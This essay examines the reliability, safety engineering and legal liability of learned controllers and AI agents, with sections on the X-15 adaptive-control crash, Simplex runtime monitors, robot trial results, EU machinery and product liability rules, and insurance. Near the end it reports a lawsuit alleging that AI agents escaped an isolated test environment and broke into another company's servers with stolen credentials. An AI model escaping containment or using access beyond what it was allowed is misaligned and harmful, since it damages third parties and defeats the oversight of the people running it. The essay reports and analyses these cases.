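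Errors also add up over a long task. If a task has $n$ steps, each succeeds with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. A 50-step task therefore succeeds about 61 percent of the time if each step is 99 percent reliable, and about 95 percent of the time if each step is 99.9 percent reliable.

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose the controller fails at every step in the 1 percent of jobs that involve a material it cannot handle, and makes no errors in the rest. The success rate per step is still 99 percent, but 99 percent of jobs now succeed. For the same success rate per step, correlation within a job therefore raises the share of jobs that succeed. But it also makes a second attempt less useful to the firm, because whatever spoiled the first is likely to spoil the next.

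Suppose a controller gets each step right 99 percent of the time, a checker catches 90 percent of the errors, and the controller retries each caught step once. If retries succeed as often as first attempts, success per step rises to about 99.9 percent. If half the retries fail for the same reason as the first attempt, it rises only to 99.45 percent.

| Success per step at first attempt | Pattern of errors | 50-step jobs that succeed |
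|---|---|---|
| 99% | Independent, no retries | 61% |
| 99.9% | Independent, no retries | 95% |
| 99% | All on the same 1% of jobs | 99% |
| 99% | 90% caught, retries as good as new | 95% |
| 99% | 90% caught, half the retries fail | 76% |

Retrying also assumes that the step can be undone. A robot can pick up a dropped box and try again, but it can't recover a bottle of wine that broke when it fell.

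Correlated failures across machines make the worst day worse without changing the average. If 100 robots each break down independently on 1 percent of days, about one is out of action on a typical day, and five or more rarely are. If they all run the same learned policy and it can't handle a new kind of packaging, all 100 may stop together on one day in a hundred. Copies of a script carry the same risk, but an engineer who can read the script is more likely to find the fault that day.

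### How adaptive controllers lose their settings

A controller that keeps changing its settings in use can also fail in ways that a frozen policy cannot. To learn how strongly a valve affects a temperature, it needs data recorded while the valve is moving. Control engineers call this movement "excitation", and a well-run process provides little of it.

Suppose that opening a steam valve by one point warms a tank by 0.2 degrees, and that the thermometer reading can be off by up to 0.1 degrees either way. If the valve moves 10 points, the measured change is 1.9 to 2.1 degrees, and the controller estimates the effect at 0.19 to 0.21 degrees per point, which is close enough. If the valve moves a tenth of a point, the real change is 0.02 degrees, and the estimate can fall anywhere between −0.8 and 1.2 degrees per point, where a negative estimate would imply that opening the valve cools the tank.

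Adaptive controllers usually give old data less weight so they can follow a changing process. During a long quiet spell, they gradually replace informative data with noise, and their settings drift. Nobody notices because a quiet process hardly needs control. But if the estimated effect of an adjustment has drifted from the correct value of 0.2 to 0.02, a controller that sets its gain in inverse proportion to that estimate will respond ten times too strongly. At the next real disturbance, it overcorrects and makes the temperature swing. Those swings provide informative data, so the settings may recover before an engineer inspects them.

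Operators can prevent this by moving the valve on purpose, though doing so does some harm to the product. BCOOLER's designers tried to learn from the old scripts' records, but those also lacked excitation, meaning enough variation in the control settings to show their effects.

### The last flight of the third X-15

The best-documented failure of an adaptive controller killed the test pilot Michael Adams on 15 November 1967. He was flying the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. The tail surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at high altitude and regained it rapidly on the way down, so a gain that was right for one part of the flight was badly wrong for another.

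Two of the three X-15s used fixed gains, and the third had an adaptive system that set its own gains. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), this system raised the gain until the control loop neared instability and began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. People wrote this rule, so the system was adaptive but not learned.

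The adaptive control system flew 65 times. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh count only two lasting faults, each affecting one axis of movement. Pilots rated the system about the same as fixed gains in thick air and better in thin air, where it damped out wobbles earlier in the descent. But it adjusted its gain using a small oscillation, which was an indirect measure of whether the gain was right. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements could look like oscillation, causing the system to cut the gain needlessly. Very large commands could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, letting the gain climb past the stable limit.

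Adams's flight suffered from both errors. Thompson and Welsh describe an electrical disturbance, probably from an experiment in a wing pod, that began about 60 seconds after launch and kept lowering the gain. The low gain would hardly have mattered lower in the atmosphere, but above the atmosphere the aircraft steered with small rockets, which switched on automatically when the average gain reached 90 percent and off when it fell to 60 percent. The rockets were therefore off most of the time Adams needed them, and no instrument showed that they were off.

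Shortly after the aircraft's highest point, Adams began using a separate manual control for the rockets. He apparently misread a display and turned the aircraft until it was flying sideways, and at 240,000 feet it went into a spin. About ten seconds later, a circuit meant to detect a broken gyroscope shut off part of the damping because the aircraft was turning faster than the circuit's designers had expected.

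The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet with the gains at their maximum. The gains needed to fall as the air thickened, but large signals still masked the oscillation that would have triggered the reduction. The tail surfaces swung up and down as fast as their actuators could drive them. Because these surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, Adams lost control of both, and the aircraft broke up at about 60,000 feet.

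Thompson and Welsh blame the adaptive system only in part. Faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final instability. But they write that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", since its purpose was to cope with whatever aircraft it was installed in. Every part worked as intended, but nobody had planned for that combination of events.

The crash is good evidence that an adaptive rule can follow a misleading signal into disaster, but it doesn't establish how often that happens. One loss in 65 flights is compatible with a true rate from one in 12 to one in about 2,600. The three X-15s made nearly 200 flights in total, so a single fatal accident unrelated to the control system would still have had about a one in three chance of happening to the adaptive aircraft. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues described the crash in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the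 X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014) as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control, but how reassuring that is depends on how many such vehicles have flown.

NASA later gave its large Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, an adaptive control system that borrows from the X-15 design, according to the agency's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. For ordinary aircraft, Thompson and Welsh had earlier concluded that a designer should want a clear advantage before accepting the extra complexity of adaptive control, because fixed gains had given satisfactory handling beyond six times the speed of sound.

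### The self-tuning controllers of the 1980s

Commercial self-tuning controllers failed less dramatically. A self-tuning regulator repeatedly fits a model to the running process and recalculates its control rule from that model. Karl Johan Åström, who developed it with Björn Wittenmark, implemented the whole method in 35 lines of Fortran. Åström recalls in *Travels in Process Reality* that the Swedish company ASEA, later part of ABB, began developing a commercial version called Novatune in 1981. A year later, the Novatune team predicted that PID control would soon be obsolete.

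Novatune and its rivals could work very well. Nachtigal tested Novatune and the Foxboro EXACT in pulp and paper mills for *Adaptive Controller Performance Evaluation* (1986) and found that the EXACT greatly improved control of a boiler loop and of acidity on a paper machine. Åström lists other successes in rolling mills, ore crushing and ship steering, where an adaptive autopilot cut fuel use by 3 percent.

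Each installation needed an expert to choose how often the controller took measurements and how far ahead it predicted, and a bad choice ruined the result. Åström says Novatune succeeded while a small, highly competent team made, sold and installed it. ASEA could not hand that work to its ordinary sales and commissioning staff.

Tore Hägglund, who worked on the next generation of products, gives a longer list of faults in *Lessons Learned during 50 Years in Control*. The controller was hard to start up with sensible values, and plant staff couldn't adjust it by hand if it performed badly. An outside disturbance, such as a drop in steam pressure, could corrupt the model by making the temperature fall while the valve was opening. Sticking valves made the loop oscillate, and the controller responded to this mechanical fault by retuning itself. In one paper-mill audit, about 30 percent of loops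 had valves that stuck or had play in them.

The much simpler relay auto-tuner, which sets the PID gains only when someone presses a button, was the product that lasted. Hägglund writes that the researchers "were wrong so many times" when they wanted something advanced and their industrial partners, who knew the operators, wanted something simple. Emerson, another supplier, found that technicians could learn to use its tuner in less than half an hour.

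Continuous adaptation came back with safeguards. Hägglund's later controller kept the PID formula and took its starting values from the auto-tuner. It stopped adapting when the process varied too little, when the valve and the measurement moved in opposite directions (a sign of an outside disturbance), and when the loop was oscillating.

Åström and Hägglund invented the relay auto-tuner, so they have some interest in a history that favours it. But Åström is also criticising his own earlier invention, and the prediction about PID has held up poorly by any account. A 2016 survey that he cites, covering 100 power-plant boiler and turbine units in Guangdong, found that 98 percent of controllers still used PID or its two-term version. This evidence shows that a firm buying a self-tuning controller also needed experts to set it up, which was not feasible in a paper mill with several thousand loops.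 It does not show that self-tuning controllers performed worse than PID when experts set them up.

### A trusted controller behind the learned one

When engineers cannot fully verify a controller, a standard approach is to limit what it can do. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine only while a simple, well-understood controller could still return it to a safe state. Crenshaw (2008) traces the argument for this design to Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

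Consider a driverless cart in a warehouse. Ten times a second, a learned controller proposes a speed and a direction. Fixed limits then clip the proposal, so that if the maximum speed is 2 metres a second and the learned controller asks for 5, the cart gets 2. Hobbs and colleagues write this kind of clipping, for a command that must stay between −1 and 1, as

$$\sigma(u) = \max(-1, \min(1, u))$$

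Even when each command is clipped to its permitted range, a series of commands can still drive the cart into a wall, so a monitor checks where each command would lead. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed yet but which no driver could stop in time. The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent a crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines such a state as recoverable.

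If the simple controller can slow the cart by 1 metre per second every second, stopping from full speed takes 2 metres. The cart covers another 0.2 metres before the next check. So the learned controller may drive at full speed while the nearest obstacle is more than 2.2 metres away. At 2.2 metres, the monitor switches control to the simple controller, which brakes.

The last safeguard is a separate interlock, such as a bumper switch that uses its own wiring to cut power to the motors on contact, whatever the software is doing. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum) presents this separation as a way to limit complexity. Separation also prevents a fault in the monitor from disabling the switch. ENEOS likewise kept its fixed limits, alarms and interlocks when it let the learned controller run its column.

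The monitor's design doesn't depend on how the main controller works, and the main controller can even be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

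This independence is the main economic attraction, because engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, and don't have to repeat that work each time the learned controller is retrained. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor should add to existing grounds for confidence in the learned controller, not replace them.

### What the limits save and what they cost

In the earlier example, a learned controller made 500 errors in a million decisions. Suppose 495 of them cost $50 each, but the other five each wreck equipment worth $50,000. The errors then cost $274,750, almost all of it from those five. If a monitor prevents each wreck by switching briefly to the simple controller, at a cost of $500 in lost production each time, the total falls to $27,250.

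The monitor will also make some needless switches. At $500 each, 200 of them would cost $100,000, and 500 would cancel the whole benefit. The firm must also pay for the engineering.

Needless switches are common because engineers have to be cautious about what the simple controller can rescue. If oil on the warehouse floor means they can count on only half the braking, the cart needs 4.2 metres to stop instead of 2.2, and it has to slow down much earlier for every obstacle. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of this lost performance. Their system uses calculations done in advance to work out the recoverable region for current conditions, and it can choose among several trusted controllers. They tested it in simulation and on a real wheeled robot, where it protected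 a controller that had learned to follow a path by imitation. Each check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, nearly 150 times longer. Designers have to allow for the longer time because a check that finishes too late can't protect the robot.

Designs also differ on what happens after the simple controller takes over. In the traditional version, it keeps control permanently (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). A single false alarm then deprives the firm of the benefits of learned control, at least until someone intervenes. Phan and colleagues instead retrain the learned controller after it proposes a dangerous action, then let it resume control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also describes a version that returns control to the learned controller once the system is safe and stable.

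Jäger and colleagues review the alternatives, which have their own drawbacks. A safety filter changes the learned command as little as possible, but near a boundary it can switch on and off repeatedly, which wears out the actuators. Blending the two controllers' commands gives smoother motion but is harder to prove safe. For example, if one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, the averaged command goes straight into it.

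All these designs cap losses only while the model of the machine is accurate enough, the sensors work, and the actuators have strength in reserve. The X-15 had a monitoring circuit too, but during the spin it registered the violent motion as a gyroscope failure and removed damping that Adams needed.

Simplex also requires a safe state that a simple controller can reach. For a cart or a picking arm, that can mean stopping, which is easy to script. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and a distillation column may need an operator or a working control loop to take over. Firms should therefore find it cheaper to try learned control where stopping is harmless. Even there, a monitor that measures an arm's position and speed can keep it from hitting someone but won't detect that it has picked the wrong shampoo, so ordinary errors like this remain as frequent as before.

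### Success rates of learned robots

Published results for learned robots come from demonstrations, home trials and factory pilots, and results from one setting are weak evidence of performance in another.

Demonstrations are the weakest evidence of reliability. Figure's dishwasher video, for example, shows 61 actions in a row. A robot with an independent 99 percent chance of success at each action would complete all 61 about 54 percent of the time. The company would therefore need about two attempts, on average, to film a perfect run with a robot too unreliable for restaurant work.

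Figure has since published a success rate for homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56 percent of trials in 30 homes where they had never been trained, though they had practised the same tasks elsewhere. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A version trained without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour completed 9 percent. These results come from the company itself, which says that general-purpose humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

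If each task took 50 independent steps, a 56 percent success rate would mean that about 98.8 percent of steps succeeded. This calculation is only illustrative, but it suggests why a robot can look competent from moment to moment and still fail to finish making the bed.

Human help can hide home robots' failures. The robot company 1X, which is taking orders for a home robot called NEO, says owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Counting every finished chore as the robot's success would include work the expert did, so a useful success rate has to be reported with an intervention rate.

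The factory evidence comes from a 2025 pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Over ten months, an earlier Figure robot picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. Salvador reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours, or roughly 72 an hour, and helped build more than 30,000 cars. The plant added safety barriers and partitions and improved its 5G coverage. One robot model did one repeated job in a prepared space, which is much easier than working in an unfamiliar bedroom.

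Those totals measure output, not the success rate or how often people intervened. The pilot could have moved 90,000 parts with a placement success rate of either 99 percent or 99.99 percent. At 99 percent, it would have had about 900 failures, or one every 83 minutes, and the robot would need an attendant close by all day. At 99.99 percent, it would have had nine failures in ten months, and the robot would hardly need an attendant.

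## Liability: who pays when a learned system fails

An attendant can clear a jam, but some failures injure people or wreck equipment. In the cost model above, the firm running the controller bears the whole loss from an error. Several firms may share that loss in practice, and how they split it affects which controller each prefers. A firm that can pass losses on to its supplier can tolerate more errors than one that can't.

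### Who can end up paying

Suppose a factory uses a robot arm that finds parts with a learned vision model. The arm swings to the wrong place, breaks a technician's wrist and stops the line until the next morning. Four firms were involved: the operator, which runs the factory; the integrator, which designed and installed the robot cell; the equipment maker, which built the arm; and the model supplier, which trained the vision model.

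Under fault-based liability, usually negligence, the technician has to show that a firm failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict product liability, the maker pays if a defect in the product broke the technician's wrist, even if it tested the product diligently. Who pays for the lost production depends mostly on contractual warranties, which set out what each firm promised the next about how the equipment would perform. A regulator can also penalize a firm for breaking a safety rule, whether or not anyone was hurt. Insurance covers some of these costs, within the policy's limits and exclusions.

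| | Operator | Integrator | Equipment maker | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Poor training or maintenance | Careless installation or testing | Careless design | Careless testing, misleading claims |
| Strict product liability | Rarely, unless it built or substantially changed the machine | Yes, if it counts as maker of the finished cell | Yes | In the EU, yes, if its model made the machine defective |
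| Warranty | Absorbs whatever its suppliers did not promise | Owes the operator the promised performance | Owes its buyer the same | Often owes little |
| Penalty | Workplace safety breaches | Selling an unsafe cell | Selling an unsafe machine | Breaches of AI or consumer law |
| Typical insurance | Injury and property cover | Professional cover | Product cover | Technology errors cover |

Countries differ in who bears the main responsibility for safety. Control Design's *NFPA 79* (2003) says that, roughly, the American approach makes the employer responsible for a safe workplace, while the European approach makes the machine builder responsible for a safe product. American employers mostly meet this responsibility through workers' compensation, which pays injured employees regardless of fault but generally bars them from suing the employer for negligence. A badly injured American worker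 therefore has a strong reason to sue the machine's maker.

One set of events can lead to several kinds of legal claim. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT combined claims of negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state also asked for civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

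### How a standard helps a firm show due care

A court judges "reasonable care" after the accident, when the danger looks obvious. A recognised technical standard helps the defendant because a committee of engineers set out beforehand what a careful maker should do, and the firm can produce test records to show that it complied. Christopher, in *Machine Safety Update*, quotes a safety consultant who advised machine builders to get into "a defendable position" before offering equipment for sale. A court may still decide that a careful firm would have done more than the standard required.

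European law gives standards a more formal role. A machine that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the legal safety requirements the standard covers. Where no such standard exists, the maker has to use its own risk assessment to argue that the machine meets those requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers in that position to follow current technical standards, and also to take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

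Under the EU's new product liability rules, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury in question. Meeting every requirement, however, protects the maker only if complying with the law made the defect unavoidable.

### Emergency stops and the PLC

Emergency stops provide the best historical test of whether safety rules hold back a new kind of controller. The new controller was the PLC, which is scripted, so the case is evidence about unfamiliar controllers and only indirectly about learned ones.

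NFPA 79, the US National Fire Protection Association's electrical standard for industrial machinery, recognises three kinds of stop, which Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* (2006) explains. A Category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once and lets the machine coast to a halt. A Category 1 stop brakes the machine under power and then cuts the power. A Category 2 stop halts the machine but leaves the power on.

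Before 2002, an emergency stop had to be Category 0. According to Control Design's *There's safety in machines*, the 1997 edition required hardwired electromechanical parts for these stops but allowed software to carry out the controlled stops in the other two categories. A factory could therefore run a whole line from a PLC and still need separate relays and wiring for the emergency stop.

The second, hardwired system was a nuisance as well as an expense. If a machine had 20 emergency stops wired in series and someone opened a gate, everything shut down and the staff had to work out which switch had done it. Pat Mosher, a controls engineer at a General Motors truck plant, told Christopher that when someone broke the beam of a light curtain at a bad moment, the hardwired system cut power to many devices, including some that posed no danger. This could leave scrap in the machine and tools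 out of position. A programmable system could stop just the dangerous part.

The restriction had a sound technical reason. Engineers understood how relays fail. The main danger is a contact that welds shut, and a safety relay links its contacts mechanically so that the circuit can detect a weld and prevent a restart. A PLC switches its outputs with solid-state parts, and one of these can fail while conducting. The motor then keeps running even though the program has set it to off in the stored list of outputs. Christopher writes that such failures were hard to anticipate without sophisticated self-monitoring, and that early PLCs also had weak controls over who could edit a safety program.

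The 2002 edition let software perform the emergency stop, on several conditions. After any single failure, the controller had to bring the machine to a safe state, keep it there until someone fixed the fault, and prevent an unintended start after the repair. It had to give people the same protection as hardwired parts would and conform to an approved design standard. It also needed a listing, an approved laboratory's confirmation that a product suits a particular use. Electromechanical parts still had to disconnect the power at the final step. The 2002 edition came about 33 years after General Motors received the first PLC prototypes.

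### What IEC 61508 supplied

NFPA 79 did not explain how to design such a controller, but a note in its annex referred readers to IEC 61508, an international standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission had published in parts between 1998 and 2000. IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly.

IEC 61508 gave engineers failure targets by defining four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency stop, level 1 means failing on fewer than one in ten demands. Each higher level lowers that limit tenfold, to one in 10,000 at level 4. Buyers could now specify a safety level, such as level 3, rather than a technology, such as relays.

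It also gave credit for diagnostics, the self-tests that find a fault before anyone needs the stop. If a part fails unnoticed at a rate $\lambda$ and a test finds the fault every $T$ hours, the chance that the part is already broken when someone presses the button is roughly

$$P \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

because a fault goes unnoticed for half the test interval on average. Suppose an output sticks on once in 50 years. With one test a year, the stop would fail on about 1 percent of demands. With an hourly test, it would fail on about one in 900,000, at least from faults that the test can detect.

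A safety PLC has such tests built into its circuits. Mosher described a version made from ordinary parts, in which a wire runs from the output back to a separate input. If the program has turned the output off but the input still detects a voltage, the controller opens a relay that cuts power to the whole output module. An output that is stuck on then has no power to deliver, which resolves the original objection to solid-state parts.

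Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are design errors, which a rate of wear can't describe. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes a process for developing it. The process includes written requirements, controlled revisions, reviews and tests, all more demanding at higher safety integrity levels, and an independent assessment. A certificate shows that the developers followed this process for one version of the software.

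### Did the rule hold back the safety PLC?

Some evidence suggests that it did. Thomas Pilz, who ran the US branch of a company selling safety controllers, complained around 2000 that NFPA 79 had left American machine builders behind Europe's. Process plants had already been using electronic safety systems for years, so the idea was already workable in some settings. J.B. Titus, who represented Siemens on the NFPA 79 committee, told Automation World that the 2002 edition accommodated techniques developed in Europe over the previous decade. All three claims come from the automation trade, and Pilz and Siemens both had products to sell.

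But Titus's dates also show that the rule can't explain most of the 33 years. If Europeans developed safety PLCs for machinery in the 1990s, there was little for the rule to block in the 1970s and 1980s. If a good product was available by 1994, the rule delayed American factories by about eight years. IEC 61508 was complete only in 2000, so the committee that wrote the 1997 edition had no finished standard to refer to, and two years is a short time for a safety committee to respond to one.

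A year after the rule ended in 2002, Control Design found "no upsurge" in programmable safety systems, which suggests that the rule had not been the main obstacle. American customers still specified hardwired controls, and a builder of packaging equipment said his firm would not use the new systems until customers asked for them. Some necessary components had no listing. Tom Tomack, an engineer at another packaging-machine builder, preferred relays because their design rules were clear and nobody could quietly reprogram them. By 2006, Christopher said adoption was faster than ever but gave no figures.

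At first the rule mostly reflected how ready the technology was, but it later probably delayed American firms by a few years. Repealing it was not enough alone to create demand, because customers also needed listed products, clear instructions and some experience of the new systems. The old rule's effect on costs is also easy to overstate, since firms could still use a PLC to run the machine, though not as the final safeguard.

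### Why a changing rule is harder to approve and insure

A certificate for a frozen controller still matches the controller running in the factory. If the controller keeps learning, the certificate describes an earlier version, and someone has to show that every version it could become is also safe. That is possible when designers limit the learning to a narrow range, for example by letting a tuner adjust a gain only between two tested values. It is much harder when millions of weights can change.

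Insurers have a similar problem with loss records. Suppose 100 plants run the same frozen controller for a year without an accident. By the rule for failure-free testing used earlier, an insurer can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3 accidents per 100 plants a year. If each accident costs $100,000, the expected loss is at most $3,000 per plant a year. If the controller instead changes every month and only the current version's record counts, the insurer has one month of evidence rather than twelve. The upper limit rises to 36 accidents per 100 plants a year, and the expected loss could be as high as $36,000 per plant.

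A real insurer would give some weight to earlier versions, so the gap would be smaller. Identical frozen copies can still fail together, but an insurer can limit how many it covers.

Makers can certify a PLC against IEC 61508, but international guidance does not yet give them an equivalent for learned control. The 2010 edition of that standard advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest safety integrity level. A 2024 joint technical report from ISO and IEC on AI and functional safety sorts AI technology by whether engineers can assess it with existing safety standards, can assess it only with additional measures, or cannot yet assess it. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements, so makers can't certify a product against it.

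### Europe's rules for machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in, before they are sold (European Parliament, *Regulation on machinery products*). Makers of ordinary logic units for safety functions, including safety PLCs, can assess their own products if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards.

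The strict category covers only systems that ensure a safety function. The learned part of the warehouse cart described earlier does not perform a safety function, so it should fall outside the category. If the maker removed the cart's bumper switch and relied on a self-learning camera system to avoid people, an independent body would have to assess that system. This requirement gives firms another reason to keep fixed operating limits around a learned controller.

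The regulation also bars a self-evolving machine from acting beyond its defined task and movement space, and requires its maker to prevent any learned change to its settings or rules that could create a hazard. People must be able to correct the machine at any time. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, which the maker keeps for a year, and a log of safety software versions must stay available for five years after each upload. The maker must also assess hazards from the way it intends the machine to evolve. EU countries set the penalties, which may be criminal for serious breaches.

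It is unclear whether the wording covers frozen policies. A neural network that learned to recognise people before sale and never changes afterwards uses machine learning, but it doesn't evolve in any ordinary sense. IBF Solutions reports that four European machinery associations asked for a postponement because of concerns about these provisions. Their *Joint industry position* names the interpretation of "self-evolving behaviour" as a particular concern.

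The January 2027 date for the Machinery Regulation still stands, according to a paper from the legislature of Northern Ireland, where the regulation also applies. Lawmakers instead postponed the separate requirements that the EU's AI Act would have added for high-risk AI in machines. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of those requirements from the AI Act for machinery and told the European Commission to write equivalents into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The European Parliament gives the same date for AI safety components in other regulated products, and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems.

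The limits on self-evolving machines apply from January 2027, so Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* overstates the gap when it objects that machinery will for a time have no AI-specific regime. But those limits don't replace the AI Act's requirements on matters such as training data and quality management. Makers also lack harmonised machinery standards covering AI, the usual way to prove compliance, which EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) noted in August were not yet available. They may rely on suitable AI Act standards in the meantime. For learned safety functions, Europe in 2026 resembles the United States in 1997, except that Europe has permitted them before writing the standard.

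### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products first sold or used after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 moved the date one day earlier.) Many national parliaments were late in turning the directive into domestic law. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve other countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

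Software now counts as a product, so a model supplier can be strictly liable alongside the maker of the machine that contains its model. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product, but not if the cause was software under its control. A maker that can send updates has that control, so if it lets a robot keep learning from customers' factories, it will struggle to blame the customer for what the robot learned.

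Responsibility can also move to the customer. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service counts as the manufacturer. An operator might count as the manufacturer if it retrains a vision model in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and the change makes the machine more dangerous.

The rules on proof could matter most for learned systems. The injured person still has to prove the defect and the causal link, but a court has to presume either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption. Its engineers can point to the rung that controlled the arm in a ladder program, but for a neural network they may have only test statistics. These show that the arm seldom fails, not that it worked correctly when the person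 was injured.

The directive does not cover most of what a factory stands to lose, because it compensates people, not companies, and excludes property used only for professional purposes. In the robot example, the technician could claim under the directive for the broken wrist, but the operator could not claim for a damaged machine or a day's lost production. For those losses, the operator would have to rely on its contracts, its insurance or a claim based on fault.

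### Chatbots and agents in court

The best-known decision on a company's automated assistant involved little money. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied, and got no refund.

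In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

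The lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems right. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, but the conversation predates ChatGPT's release, so the answer may well have come from a script. Rivers held that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page. On that reasoning, a firm that replaces a scripted assistant with a learned one is just as responsible for the answers, and the change matters only if it affects how often they are wrong.

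The decision is a limited guide to later cases. It does not bind other courts, and Moffatt and Air Canada both appeared without lawyers. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but failed to produce them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' actions rather than their advice. In July, the agents had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give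 up any profits from the risky ones.

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

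No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI was both the model supplier and the operator, so the case won't settle how the two should divide a loss when they are different firms. The most useful part for other firms may be the state's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). However a judge rules on that argument, a company whose agent breaks into someone else's system in 2027 will find it harder to claim that nobody could have expected it.

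### Supplier contracts and insurance

An operator that pays for an agent's mistake may try to recover the money from the model supplier, but its contract will often prevent this. Business software suppliers commonly refuse to guarantee that the output is correct, and cap their total liability at about a year's fees. Suppose a firm pays $60,000 a year for a model, and an agent built on it issues $400,000 in mistaken refunds. Under such a cap, even if the firm could prove a breach of contract, it would recover at most $60,000 and lose at least $340,000.

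Such a cap doesn't affect an injured person's claim under the EU directive, because contracts cannot reduce what that person is owed, but it can determine which firm ends up paying. A machine maker may agree to give up its right to recover from a small software supplier, and the directive upholds that agreement. Reed Smith advises companies to settle in their supplier contracts who indemnifies whom, who is responsible for safety updates, and who must provide the information needed to defend a claim. A large manufacturer can negotiate such terms, but a small firm that buys access to a model online generally has to accept the supplier's.

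Insurance could fill the gap, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing exclusions. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November these were spreading through policies for general liability and for professional mistakes (errors and omissions). Most of the businesses affected had not checked their coverage.

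Many other policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, in which this silence could lead to disputed claims. In cyber insurance, for example, insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, and agents have reopened the question (*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, Claims Journal, 2026). If a firm's own agent deletes its customer records using a password the firm gave it, nobody has broken in, so a policy that covers only break-ins might not pay.

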